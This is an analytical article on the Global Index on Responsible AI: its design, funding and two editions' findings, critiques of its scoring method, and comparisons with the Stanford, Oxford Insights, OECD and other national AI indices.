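# The Global Index on Responsible AI: reception, criticism and comparison with other AI indices

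## What the index measures and what its two editions found

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) ranks countries by how far their laws, policies and institutions protect human rights in the use of artificial intelligence. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank based in South Africa, published the first edition in June 2024, covering 138 countries, and the second in July 2026, covering 135.

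GIRAI is a composite index. Its makers put a large number of indicators on a common scale, weight them and combine them into a single score between 0 and 100. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country requires disclosure of government algorithms. The single score makes it possible to rank countries, but it hides how each country earned its score. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, the report on the first edition, give the example of Japan and Slovenia, which had similar totals. Slovenia had strong written rules but much less government activity, while Japan was fairly weak on rules and strong on activity.

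### Who makes it, who pays, and why

Research ICT Africa, a research organisation in Cape Town, first led the project, which is older than the Center. The team announced it at a side event of the 2021 Summit for Democracy, soon after UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Rachel Adams, who later co-founded the Center, explained the reasoning in *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022). Governments had agreed to principles, and Adams wanted information on whether they were acting on them.

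Adams chose human rights as the standard because governments had already accepted them, so the benchmarks would not be one think tank's own. More than 170 countries have ratified the international bill of rights. She also wanted to keep the ranking fair to poor countries by borrowing "progressive realisation", a rule from the law on social and economic rights that requires a state to make progress as far as its resources allow.

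Adams also took the standard objections to human rights seriously. Treaties often have little force where states have not written them into domestic law, they place duties on governments rather than companies, and their history is Western. She answered the charge of Western bias with a plan to consult women's groups, indigenous scholars of AI and organisations from the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and with a team drawn from those regions. She called corporate accountability critical to responsible AI, yet the first edition left out the conduct of large technology firms and counted the private sector only for its own initiatives on responsible AI.

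The index was also meant to cover neglected regions. Adams and colleagues complained that Europeans and North Americans dominated the discussion of what governments should do about AI, and that data from elsewhere were scarce. They therefore hired a researcher in every country they covered, 41 of them in Africa, and worked through regional partners. One partner, the Georgian non-profit Institute for Development of Freedom of Information (IDFI), handled 12 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and helped to pilot the method, as it explained in *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024).

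Canada has paid for both editions, chiefly through its International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries. The US aid agency, USAID, also gave a grant for the first. In *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, IDRC also lists Global Affairs Canada and French support through the Paris Peace Forum. For the second edition, the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) joined IDRC as a main funder. The Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) thanked the FCDO, and not USAID, for making the launch of the index possible, but the credits printed in the first edition name USAID and not the FCDO. The FCDO later supported a set of briefs based on the first edition's data, which may explain the discrepancy.

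Canada, the United States, Britain and France helped fund the index, which also ranks them. Readers concerned about this can at least examine the first edition's country-level data, which the Center released openly. The Center promised to do the same for the second edition.

### The first edition

Adams and colleagues consider AI responsible when the people who design, build, deploy and govern it respect and protect all human rights and follow the principles of AI ethics, from initial design to everyday use. They hold everyone in a country's AI ecosystem responsible for the human, social and environmental effects of their decisions.

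The index measures something much narrower than that. It counts laws and initiatives but, by its makers' own account, does not directly assess their quality or capture how far the AI systems in a country meet responsible standards. A high score therefore means that a country has many relevant rules and much activity around AI, not that people there are treated well when AI is used. When it reported the Netherlands' first place in 2024, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reminded readers of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly branded tens of thousands of people as fraudsters on the basis of opaque and biased models.

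The first edition had 19 topics, which its authors called thematic areas, in three dimensions:

- Human Rights and AI, with seven areas, among them gender equality, children's rights and data protection.
- Responsible AI Governance, with nine, among them national AI policy, public procurement and access to redress.
- Responsible AI Capacities, with three, among them international cooperation.

Three pillars, or categories of evidence, cut across the dimensions. "Government frameworks" covered national laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines. "Government actions" covered steps to develop or carry out those frameworks, and government initiatives that were not based on a framework. "Non-state actors" covered the work of universities, civil society groups and companies. Each country's researcher answered 98 questions per area, 1,862 in all, about the period from November 2021 to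 November 2023. Reviewers then checked the answers, and the team adjusted the pillar scores using outside data on matters such as the rule of law.

Georgia, for example, scored 17.83 and came 60th, in the top half of the ranking, although it had no national AI policy and very little in place outside banking. IDFI reports scores of 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for non-state actors. The frameworks score came largely from a National Bank order on the risks of AI models in finance, which touched on five of the nine governance areas, and from a data protection law that gives people the right to contest automated decisions.

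The Netherlands led with just over 86 points, followed by Germany with nearly 83 and Ireland with nearly 75, according to Computable. The United Kingdom and the United States completed the top five that the Center announced in *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024). Belgium, in 24th place, scored nearly 39, and South Sudan scored 0.47. Two thirds of the countries scored 25 or less, and about one in twelve scored above 50.

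The Center's first finding was that a country can have an AI policy without having much responsible AI. Thirty-nine percent of the countries had a national AI strategy, but Adams and colleagues judged that most of these strategies could not be enforced and that few included a broad range of responsible AI principles. Among the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50, 79% had a strategy, so having one was not enough for a high score. Specific protections were rarer, with 43 countries having frameworks that provided for impact assessments of AI, 35 for redress when AI causes harm, and 24 for public procurement. Of the 33 frameworks on workers' rights, only seven were enforceable laws.

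Civil society and universities were often ahead of the state. In 67 countries at least one non-state actor was working on gender equality in AI, while only 24 governments had a framework on it. International cooperation was the highest-scoring area everywhere, but the evidence behind the scores was weak. Most countries scored well by citing their adoption of the UNESCO Recommendation, which every UNESCO member had adopted, and their commitment to its implementation tools.

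### From an annual index to a two-year gap

Adams and colleagues promised to publish the index every year, with six further editions by 2030. They planned to start collecting data for the second edition in September 2024 and to publish it in early 2025. Evidence collection began a year late, in September 2025, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Financial Nigeria, in *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*, gives the publication date as 8 July 2026. Kuria (2026) reports in *AI4D at AI for Good and Geneva AI Week 2026* that Adams and her colleague Nicolas Grossman presented the second edition in Geneva that month, in the same week as a UN meeting on AI governance.

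Between the two editions, the Center used its existing data for *Unpacking AI's Human Rights Challenges*, a series of eight briefs on subjects such as gender, language and the rule of law. It published no new scores in that time, and by the summer of 2026 the most recent evidence in the first edition was more than two and a half years old. The second edition covers evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, which leaves out the nine months before publication.

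### The second edition

The Center rebuilt the index after consulting regional experts. It replaced the earlier three dimensions with five: Trust and Safety, Labour and Skills, Inclusion and Diversity, Ethics and Sustainability, and AI Use in Public Service Delivery. The pillars also changed, and are now AI Policy, Civil Society Engagement and Enabling Conditions. AI Policy now covers both the existence of laws and policies and evidence that they are being carried out, such as a budget, an oversight body or monitoring.

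The Center again hired one local expert per country. It reported collecting more than 68,000 data points in its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, and more than 100,000 in its 2025/2026 annual report. The two figures may cover different things, but neither is a good guide to quality.

The average score was about 35 out of 100. Countries of the Global North averaged 55 and those of the Global South 27. Africa had the lowest regional average, at 22. Seventy-three countries, or 54%, had a national AI policy or an equivalent framework.

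The new emphasis on implementation produced probably the most useful figure in the release. Where a country had an active framework on one of the index's topics, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. These figures may understate implementation, because researchers can only count what they can find evidence of, and some governments publish little. The variation between topics is harder to explain by missing evidence. In Africa, the implementation rate was about 66% for frameworks on labour and skills and about 20% for those on ethics and sustainability.

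The Center also reported fast growth in the Global South, where the average country's frameworks covered 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. This was an 88% increase (Financial Nigeria misreported it as a rise *to* 88%), compared with 35% in the Global North, where the average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. The South's percentage increase was larger because it started from a lower base, but the gap between the two groups grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Most of what the South added was soft law, with 78% of its framework cases non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

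Transparency and explainability was the strongest indicator, with some framework in place in 58% of countries, but only 18% required disclosure of the AI systems that government itself uses, the weakest indicator. The researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

The figures on work and children are similarly lopsided. More countries had frameworks on retraining workers (72) than on protecting them (39). More also had frameworks on AI literacy (71) than on children's rights (55), and only 27 of those 55 showed any sign of implementation. Training people to use AI is popular and uncontroversial, so it is not very surprising that it spreads faster than rules that constrain employers or developers.

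Norway led the 2026 ranking with 74.66, ahead of Italy (72.71), Ireland (71.39), France (70.32) and the Netherlands (69.58). European countries filled the first ten places. Brazil came 11th with 63.3, and Chile came 14th with 61.91. The United States, fifth in 2024, scored 53.34 and dropped out of the top 15.

Some placings below the top of the ranking do not match countries' strength in AI. The Kyrgyz Republic scored 51.64, more than South Korea, Singapore or China. Nigeria, the highest-scoring African country, came 38th with 45.93, also ahead of Singapore and China. Whitehead (2026), in a headline that begins *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, warned that this is not the same as deploying AI. Countries can also place well despite AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk. The Center noted documented cases of such uses in Kenya and Ghana, which rank third and fourth in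 Africa, and in Uganda.

The Netherlands' score fell from just over 86 points to 69.58, but the Center had changed the index's dimensions, pillars and indicators between editions, so the drop alone is not evidence that Dutch policy got worse.

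## How a country's score is made, and what critics say of each step

Published criticism that names GIRAI is scarce. The most direct is in Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a September 2025 review of nine indexes for the Portulans Institute, a research organisation. *Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025) uses data from GIRAI's first edition to study privacy and security, and lists the method's limitations. Readers have to infer other possible weaknesses from how a score is made. Georgia is a convenient example because IDFI published the country's score on each pillar.

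### What the questionnaire counts

One document could earn a country points in several of the 19 areas, as the National Bank's order on AI in finance did for Georgia. This is reasonable, since a single order can deal with both accountability and transparency, but it also lets a government earn points across the index with one strategy that mentions every area.

Puerta Pereira's first objection is that GIRAI measures stated commitments and policies, not the actual deployment of AI. This is right about deployment, as Adams and colleagues had already acknowledged, but it overstates the role of commitments. Written frameworks supplied only 40% of the first edition's score, and the rest came from the activities of governments, universities, companies and civil society groups. Some of this activity was fairly limited, though. For example, the universities that the report praises in South and Central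 America had organised conferences and training as well as doing research.

The second edition partly addresses the objection, because its researchers looked separately at whether governments were carrying out their frameworks. But a government can carry out its framework and still use AI badly. Its regulator may have staff and a budget, for example, yet never examine a bad model that the welfare office runs.

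The second edition's evidence of government misuse of AI comes closer to what Puerta Pereira asked for. The Global Center on AI Governance did not say in its press release whether, or by how much, this evidence lowers a country's score.

### Who answers the questions

Puerta Pereira also objects that scores depend on "available self-reported data". This is wrong if it means that governments grade themselves, because the researchers were local experts. Kumar and colleagues describe standardised, closed questions with supporting evidence for every answer. A handbook defined the terms, gave examples of what counted and explained where to look. The team had first tried the method in ten countries, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Global Index on Responsible AI*.

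Several people then checked the answers. The Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia supervised the researchers in 15 Asian countries. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) explains that the think tank's staff approved or rejected each questionnaire against a set of guidelines, passed it to reviewers and then helped the researcher address their comments. Puerta Pereira considers this large research network the index's main strength.

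Governments write many of the documents that researchers cite, and some governments publish far more than others. Kumar and colleagues warn that this could tilt the results towards government transparency and away from how well responsible AI works in practice. A ministry that puts every consultation online gives researchers plenty of evidence. If another ministry has a sound internal rule but never publishes it, the researcher will probably record nothing, so the rule won't affect the country's score.

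A defender could reply that people can hardly invoke a rule they cannot find, so a human rights index should give secret rules little credit. This argument works well for laws but less well for internal audits or the staffing of an oversight body, which may protect people even if no one outside knows about them. The second edition relies more on evidence about such measures, so the problem has probably grown.

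Local researchers help here, because they read the language and know which agencies to look at. Having only one per country creates another problem, which neither Puerta Pereira nor Kumar and colleagues discuss. If Georgia's researcher was strict and Armenia's was generous, the gap in scores would look like a difference between the countries. The usual test is to have two people assess the same country independently and to publish how often they agree. Adams and colleagues give no such figure in their report.

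The index's layers of review are only a partial substitute. A reviewer abroad can see when a cited law does not support an answer, but would struggle to notice a law the researcher missed. Regional supervision could also make scores differ between regions if one hub was more demanding than another.

The Global Center on AI Governance recruited for the second edition through an open call, which drew more than 1,000 applicants, and simplified the review process, according to its 2025/2026 annual report. In *Invitation to Collaborate*, a letter to a network of research centres, the Center's executive director, Adeleke, asked institutions in Europe and North America to contribute without pay because money was short and the Center was keeping its funds for other regions. Adeleke wanted researchers at master's or doctoral level and estimated 20 hours of training followed by 40 to 60 hours of data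 collection and review.

That is little time to research a whole country. The second edition covers 17 topics, according to an event listing by Media Party (2026), a journalism conference, which leaves roughly two and a half to three and a half hours for each. A hurried researcher is more likely to miss evidence than to invent it. If unpaid work affected the results, it therefore probably lowered the scores of rich countries, though European countries still took the first ten places.

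### From answers to a score

The team converted the answers into numbers using rules set in advance. This produced 57 values for Georgia, one for each of the 19 areas under each of the three pillars. Adams and colleagues describe the next steps only in outline, and refer readers to the index's website for the full method. Kumar and colleagues supply more of the detail:

1. The team put each value on a scale from 0 to 100 with a minimum–maximum formula. In its standard form this is 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).
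2. It averaged the 19 areas within each pillar, giving every area the same weight.
3. It multiplied the result by a coefficient, a number that stands for how well the country's institutions work. The lowest possible coefficient was 0.25.
4. It added up the pillars, with weights of 40% for government frameworks, 40% for government actions and 20% for non-state actors.

(Kumar and colleagues put the coefficient before the averaging, and Adams and colleagues put it after. If a country has one coefficient per pillar, the result is the same.)

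Georgia's published figures make it possible to check the last step:

| Pillar | Georgia's score | Weight | Points in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 28.30 | 0.4 | 11.32 |
| Government actions | 7.93 | 0.4 | 3.17 |
| Non-state actors | 16.69 | 0.2 | 3.34 |
| **Total** | | | **17.83** |

The total matches Georgia's official score to two decimal places, which is good evidence that the weights are right. It also shows that the pillar scores IDFI published already include the coefficient. These figures do not list Georgia's coefficients, so this example uses a hypothetical one. If Georgia's coefficient for frameworks were 0.7, its score of 28 would have been about 40 before the adjustment.

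The arithmetic also explains how Georgia reached the top half of the ranking without a national AI policy. Each area is one nineteenth of a pillar, so going from zero to full marks for a framework in one area adds at most 2.1 points to a country's total. A national AI policy counts the same as a framework for competition authorities. This equal weighting is debatable, but any other weighting would also have needed justification.

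### What the coefficient and the weights do to the ranking

Adams and colleagues built the coefficient from World Bank and Freedom House data on the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, corruption, and the freedoms of expression and association. This was reasonable, because the same law is likely to protect people better where courts and civil servants do their jobs. The coefficient was therefore the first edition's way of addressing the complaint that it rewarded promises.

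The coefficients can change a country's score substantially. In an invented example, two countries have identical evidence, worth 60 points on every pillar, but one has a coefficient of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The first scores 54, which would have put it in the top twelfth of the 2024 ranking, and the second scores 24, which would have put it in the bottom two thirds. A country with the minimum coefficient on all three pillars could not score more than 25 even with perfect evidence in every area, and a new law would earn it only a quarter of the points available to a country with a coefficient of 1.

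The coefficient tends to work against the aim of judging poor states by what they can afford, because these states often have weaker institutions. Adams set out that aim in the 2022 design paper, which the funding programme AI4D also published. The minimum of 0.25 reduces the effect but does not remove it. Separate scores for effort and likely effect would make the trade-off visible, but the first edition's ranking combines them.

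The coefficient also rests partly on opinion. According to the World Bank's methodology paper, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), its governance measures draw on 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and expert assessments. These sources concern government in general, so a country with a reputation for corruption loses points on AI even if its AI regulator is honest.

Researchers who use the scores need to be careful for the same reason. If they find that GIRAI scores rise with the rule of law, that is partly because the rule of law is one of the index's inputs. Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between countries' scores on data protection and on transparency (1 would be a perfect match), and infer that the two often develop together. That may well be true, but if the area scores include the coefficient, it also moves them together.

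Still, the coefficient cannot explain most of the gap between rich and poor countries. Kumar and colleagues calculate an average score of 64.16 for countries they class as developed and 2.86 for those they class as underdeveloped, a ratio of about 22 to 1. The coefficient ranges from 0.25 to 1, so it could account for a factor of four at most. The evidence itself must have differed by a factor of at least five and a half.

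The weights affect some countries more than others. With equal weights for the three pillars, Georgia would have scored 17.64, almost the same as its actual score. Slovenia and Japan had similar totals but opposite strengths, so shifting weight towards written rules would have moved Slovenia up and Japan down. Kumar and colleagues call the weights theoretical assumptions that may not capture everything relevant.

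The standard way to deal with this is a sensitivity test, which recalculates the ranking with different weights and adjustments to show how far each country moves. Neither the first edition's report nor the press release for the second contains one. Without it, readers cannot tell whether Georgia, ranked 60th, could as easily have been 50th or 70th. The founder of the Paris Peace Forum, which gave the project an award in 2022, was unconcerned about such choices. In a foreword to the first report, the founder wrote that all index methods are "more akin to the famous sausage factory than any scientific protocol", but that this one was solid.

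### Comparing the two editions

The Global Center on AI Governance promised in its *Open Call* (November 2025) for web developers that the next edition would have both new thematic dimensions and comparisons over time. Doing both is hard because a change in a country's score may then result from changes in the questions rather than in the country.

Large changes in scores between the first and second editions suggest that the new method gives low-scoring countries more points and high-scoring ones fewer. Kumar and colleagues put Africa's average in the first edition at 5.83, and in the second it was 22. Over the same period the United States fell from 72.8 to 53.34 and the Netherlands lost more than 16 points. It is very unlikely that African governance of AI became almost four times as good in two years while governance in two of the leading countries got much worse. The new pillar for enabling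 conditions may be one cause of the changes, if it credits countries for general conditions that exist even without AI policy.

The Center bases its main claim about progress on the growing number of topics that countries' frameworks cover, rather than on overall scores. This is a better basis for comparison, but it depends on how the Center matched the 19 old areas to the 17 new topics, which it did not explain in the press release.

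The Center could have made a sound comparison between the two editions either by counting only the topics that appear in both or by sorting the first edition's evidence under the new headings. Simply comparing the count of old areas in 2024 with the count of new topics in 2026 would be much weaker. The second edition covers AI's environmental effects, for example, a topic that was not among the first edition's 19 areas. If the Center treated a country's earlier score on it as zero, a framework that already existed in 2023 would look like progress.

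The published figures are at least consistent with each other. The Center counted 306 new cases of a country covering a topic, 203 of them in the Global South and 103 in the North. The average increase was 2.2 topics per country in the South and 2.9 in the North, which implies about 92 southern countries and 36 northern ones, or 128 in all. That is slightly fewer than the 135 countries in the second edition, as one would expect if the Center compared only countries that appear in both editions. The figures do not show how the Center matched the topics.

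Comparisons of single topics are probably safer. The number of countries with a framework on gender and AI rose from 24 to 55, while the number with one on labour protection rose only from 33 to 39. Definitions may have changed here too, but the gap between the two increases is large enough that it is probably real. The share of countries with a national AI policy rose from 39% to 54%, although the later figure also includes "equivalent" frameworks.

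### Errors and inconsistent figures

The Global Center on AI Governance has publicly corrected one error. The first edition's report, published on 13 June 2024, included a box that praised Palestine's work on a draft Arab charter of AI ethics but contained an inaccurate map. On 22 July the Center apologised in its *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024). It called the error purely technical, denied any political intention and promised to publish a revised report. The mistake was embarrassing for an organisation that presents itself as a voice for neglected regions, but it did not affect any country's score.

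Another apparent error, in a chart of the world's population by GIRAI score, affects the findings more directly. Adams and colleagues give the same figure, 729 million people, for countries scoring between 50 and 75 and for those scoring above 75. Only the Netherlands and Germany scored above 75, and together they have about 100 million people. The chart also puts about 6.26 billion people in countries scoring 50 or less, while the figure in the text beside it is "nearly 6 billion".

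The second edition's two counts of data points are harder to judge. The Center attributes 68,000 to the 135 local experts and 100,000 to a network of more than 150 people who collected and validated evidence. The larger count may include reviewers' entries, but the Center does not reconcile the two in either document. The counts average about 500 and 740 data points per country. Both averages are far below the 1,862 questions each researcher was asked in the first edition, so the Center seems to have shortened the questionnaire considerably, which may have been wise given the hours it asked of people.

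## How GIRAI differs from the Stanford, Oxford Insights and OECD measures

GIRAI is one of several sources for comparing countries on AI. Stanford University measures how much AI research and development goes on in a country. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, estimates how well a government can use AI to benefit the public. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, checks how far its members have carried out the AI policies they agreed on. A country can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

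### What each measure covers

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs two projects that are easy to confuse. One, the *AI Index Report 2026*, is a long annual survey of the field. It doesn't give countries an overall score but compares them on individual measures, and their order depends on the measure. The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five, according to The Korea Times (2026). But South Korea came first on AI patents per person, with three times the American rate.

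Stanford HAI's report has a chapter on responsible AI, but it deals largely with AI systems and the companies that make them. For example, it reports that a public database recorded 362 harmful or nearly harmful AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, and that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. These figures are of little use for judging which countries protect people well. GIRAI has the opposite limitation, since it does not test AI systems.

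Stanford's other project, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, does score countries. It is an interactive tool that uses public data to compare AI activity in 36 countries (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024). Users can customise the comparison to focus on, say, research or talent.

Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which until 2024 measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) is based on a broader question, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" It has six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The governance pillar is the closest to GIRAI because it covers principles and practices that protect people's rights. But a country that is weak on governance can make up for it with data centres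 and a strong AI industry.

The six pillars evidently do not count equally. A simple average of the published pillar scores would put Denmark fifth, but it came 11th, behind China in 8th. China beat Denmark on only two pillars, AI infrastructure and development and diffusion, so these must carry extra weight. The 2024 edition used simple averages throughout, according to *Data Critique*, a page from a university project on the index. China ranked 23rd in that edition, and the new method may account for some of its rise.

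The OECD.AI Policy Observatory has followed national AI policies for years and has a public database of government initiatives, which does not score them. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) added a composite measure, the OECD.AI Index, with one component for each of the OECD's five recommendations to governments. These cover research investment, the wider conditions for AI, governance, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

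The OECD does not intend its index as a country ranking and warns users to be careful with year-to-year changes, which is more cautious than GIRAI's approach. However, OECD staff presented the method and results to a working party of member governments five times during development. Those governments know their own policies well, but because the index measures their countries, they also have an interest in how the results look.

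| Measure | Main subject | Evidence | How its makers combine it | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI, 2026 | Protection of human rights in the use of AI | Local researchers' findings on laws, implementation and civil society | Three pillars, one score | 135 |
| Stanford AI Index Report, 2026 | The state of AI | Data on models, patents, incidents, companies and policy | No overall score | Varies by measure |
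| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 | AI activity | 42 indicators from public data | Eight pillars, which users can customise | 36 |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | Governments' ability to use AI for public benefit | 69 indicators on policy, infrastructure and the economy | 14 dimensions, six pillars, one score | 195 |
| OECD.AI Index, 2026 | Implementation of the OECD's AI recommendations | 28 AI-specific indicators, with estimates for missing values | Five components, one composite | OECD members |

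Two other indices are closer to GIRAI in aim. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a comparison of seven indices, describes the AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE) as covering 40 countries with 43 indicators. One of AGILE's four pillars is the level of AI development, so a large AI industry raises a country's governance score. China ranked first and the United States second.

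The AI and Democratic Values Index has no such component. In the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), policy experts rate countries on 12 metrics and sort them into tiers. The first edition (2021) covered 30 countries, and the next covered 50. Tiers probably suit these judgements better than scores to two decimal places, which suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

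### Weak points in the rivals' data

Chatham House, a London policy institute, complained in 2023 that the data behind such comparisons were self-reported and skewed toward certain regions. Newer editions have only partly addressed these problems.

Oxford Insights has done the most to widen coverage, and its 2025 edition assesses 195 countries, its highest number so far. It also invites governments to submit evidence of their work for the 2026 edition, which could fill gaps but favours governments with staff to spare for the task. Oxford Insights concedes that its index probably underrates China, because outsiders can see so little of what the Chinese government does with AI.

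Oxford Insights also published incorrect scores and ranks in the same edition in December 2025, and replaced the report in January 2026. South Korea rose from 8th, the rank The Asia Business Daily reported at the time, to 5th. The Kyrgyz Republic fell from 116th, the rank reported in AKIpress' *Kyrgyzstan ranks 116th in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026), to 119th. Some news stories still carry the wrong numbers, so it is safer to take 2025 ranks from the corrected table.

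Coverage remains a problem at the OECD. When the OECD began work on its index, its *AI Index* page promised a "global and inclusive" measure covering as many countries as possible. The published version covers only members, although the OECD hopes to add other countries that have adopted its AI principles. The older policy database covers more countries and has since added several, including Nigeria, Rwanda and Uzbekistan, but it contains blank and duplicate entries. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* had to remove both before counting, and one of the duplicates was Argentina's national AI plan.

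Stanford HAI acknowledges that its incident data is skewed toward incidents reported in English-language media, because the human editors who maintain the main database see more of them. The 2026 report therefore also uses an OECD monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. This helps reduce the language skew, but incidents that no journalist reports are still missing from both sources.

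### Do the indices agree?

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, tested whether the main indices score countries similarly. The study starts with five: Oxford's readiness index, Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, an index of AI capacity from the news company Tortoise Media, the AI Preparedness Index from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the OECD's Going Digital measures. Levy Yeyati put the scores on a common scale and calculated the correlation between each pair of indices, using the countries that appear in both.

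Oxford's index and the IMF's were closely correlated, at 0.93, as were Tortoise's and Stanford's, at 0.88. Tortoise's index and Going Digital were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. The average correlation for the five indices was 0.47, which the study gives as 47%.

Levy Yeyati then added AGILE and GIRAI, and the average correlation fell to 0.33. The two additions raised the number of pairs from 10 to 21, so the 11 new pairs must have averaged only about 0.20. The correlation between GIRAI and the Vibrancy Tool was −0.44, so countries with more AI activity tended to score lower on responsible AI.

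The study blames five structural problems for the disagreement:

- The makers of the indices define AI readiness differently.
- They measure what is easy to count, and miss informal innovation and work documented in languages other than English.
- Their data are out of date by the time they publish.
- They apply the same yardstick to rich and poor countries.
- Their choice of indicators carries political assumptions, which governments then start to follow.

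The last problem leads to the study's most serious charge, that governments "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI, for example, aimed to rank the country among the world's top 15 in AI. It ranked 15th in Oxford's 2025 edition. Levy Yeyati also mentions the United Arab Emirates' AI ministries, and Latin American governments that published strategies in English with hardly any budget to carry them out.

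These examples show that some governments care about rankings, but not that any government spent money badly as a result, and Levy Yeyati calls the Latin American evidence anecdotal. The charge is still plausible and could also be made against GIRAI, though the second edition's checks on implementation should make a purely cosmetic strategy less rewarding.

Levy Yeyati proposes two replacements. One is a composite rebuilt from comparable parts of the existing indices, with GIRAI among the sources on inclusion. The other has no global ranking and lets each country choose modules that suit its priorities and measure its progress against its own goals. The second approach would reduce the incentive to pursue a higher rank, but it would also make it easy for a government to leave out the subjects on which it does badly, such as surveillance.

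### What the low correlations show

A low correlation between two indices may mean that one is wrong or that they measure different things. GIRAI and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool clearly measure different things. Countries score higher on the Stanford tool for research and notable models, and there is no strong reason to expect a country that produces many models to also protect children's rights, which GIRAI covers. If the two had matched closely, GIRAI would have added little to the Stanford tool.

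The correlation of −0.44 is also based on 36 countries at most. Stanford's Vibrancy Tool leaves out most of the poor countries in GIRAI, which have little AI activity and few AI rules. Adding them would probably push the correlation up, perhaps above zero. With so few countries, a few large differences in rank can affect the correlation a lot. In Levy Yeyati's data, Estonia was 6th in GIRAI and 32nd of 36 in the Vibrancy Tool, while China was 32nd in GIRAI and 2nd in the Vibrancy Tool.

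Levy Yeyati used GIRAI's first edition and Oxford's 2023 edition. Both organisations have since redesigned their measures, so those data no longer describe the current indices. The study also used the OECD's Going Digital measures, which cover the digital economy in general. It appeared three months before the OECD.AI Index, so none of its results apply to that index.

There are also signs of errors in the study's calculations. Levy Yeyati writes that GIRAI "barely correlates with the others", but the study's appendix gives correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between GIRAI's government scores and Oxford's score for governance and ethics. GIRAI's score for responsible AI capacities correlates at 0.82 with Oxford's score for infrastructure. It is very hard to see how the overall scores could be almost unrelated when their components correlate this strongly.

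According to the notes to one chart, the data cover 274 countries for GIRAI's first edition, which included only 138, so the dataset may contain nearly every country twice. According to a footnote, the Vibrancy Tool includes no Latin American countries, yet the study estimates how much lower Latin American countries score on it, which requires data on at least one. The average of 0.33 therefore does not reliably show how GIRAI relates to the other indices.

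The current editions can be roughly compared using 2026 GIRAI scores for 25 countries, 24 from the Global Center on AI Governance's press release and one from Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* (2026). Across these countries, the correlation between GIRAI and Oxford's governance pillar is about 0.45, or 0.55 without the Kyrgyz Republic. The correlation for all countries is probably higher, because most of the 25 are leaders in their regions and leaving out low scorers usually makes a correlation smaller. The top performers also broadly overlap, since all of GIRAI's top 15 are in the top third of Oxford's ranking.

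### Six countries compared

The Center's press release gives world ranks only for the top 15 countries, but the other published scores narrow down the rest.

| Country | GIRAI 2026 score | GIRAI 2026 rank (of 135) | Oxford 2025 rank (of 195) | Oxford governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.66 | 1 | 10 | 94.02 |
| United States | 53.34 | 21–34 | 1 | 82.50 |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 51.64 | 23–36 | 119 | 30.98 |
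| Nigeria | 45.93 | 38 | 70 | 78.13 |
| Singapore | 45.21 | 40–46 | 7 | 78.30 |
| China | 43.58 | 41–47 | 8 | 91.14 |

Of these six countries, the OECD.AI Index covers only Norway and the United States. In Levy Yeyati's data from the Vibrancy Tool, the United States scores highest of the countries shown, at 75, and China is second, at 35.

The United States does better in Oxford's index than in GIRAI because Oxford gives it the world's highest scores for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, neither of which is GIRAI's main focus. On governance alone, the United States is behind Norway in Oxford's data too.

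Nigeria and Singapore are 63 places apart in Oxford's ranking but almost level in GIRAI. Oxford's governance pillar also scores them almost equally, at 78.13 and 78.30, so the two indices rate these countries similarly on governance and differ only in what else they count. Singapore is far ahead in Oxford's overall ranking because of its infrastructure, its industry and its government's use of AI. Nigeria's position in GIRAI is partly due to a 2025 national strategy and to work on AI literacy and children's rights, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026).

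The Kyrgyz Republic is much harder to explain. The Times of Central Asia's *Responsible AI Rankings* (2024) reported that Uzbekistan, not the Kyrgyz Republic, came first in Central Asia in GIRAI's first edition. The country has only a few hundred AI specialists, according to the World Bank. Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan lags behind in the global AI race* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 8.2% of the country's people use generative AI, compared with 60.9% in Singapore.

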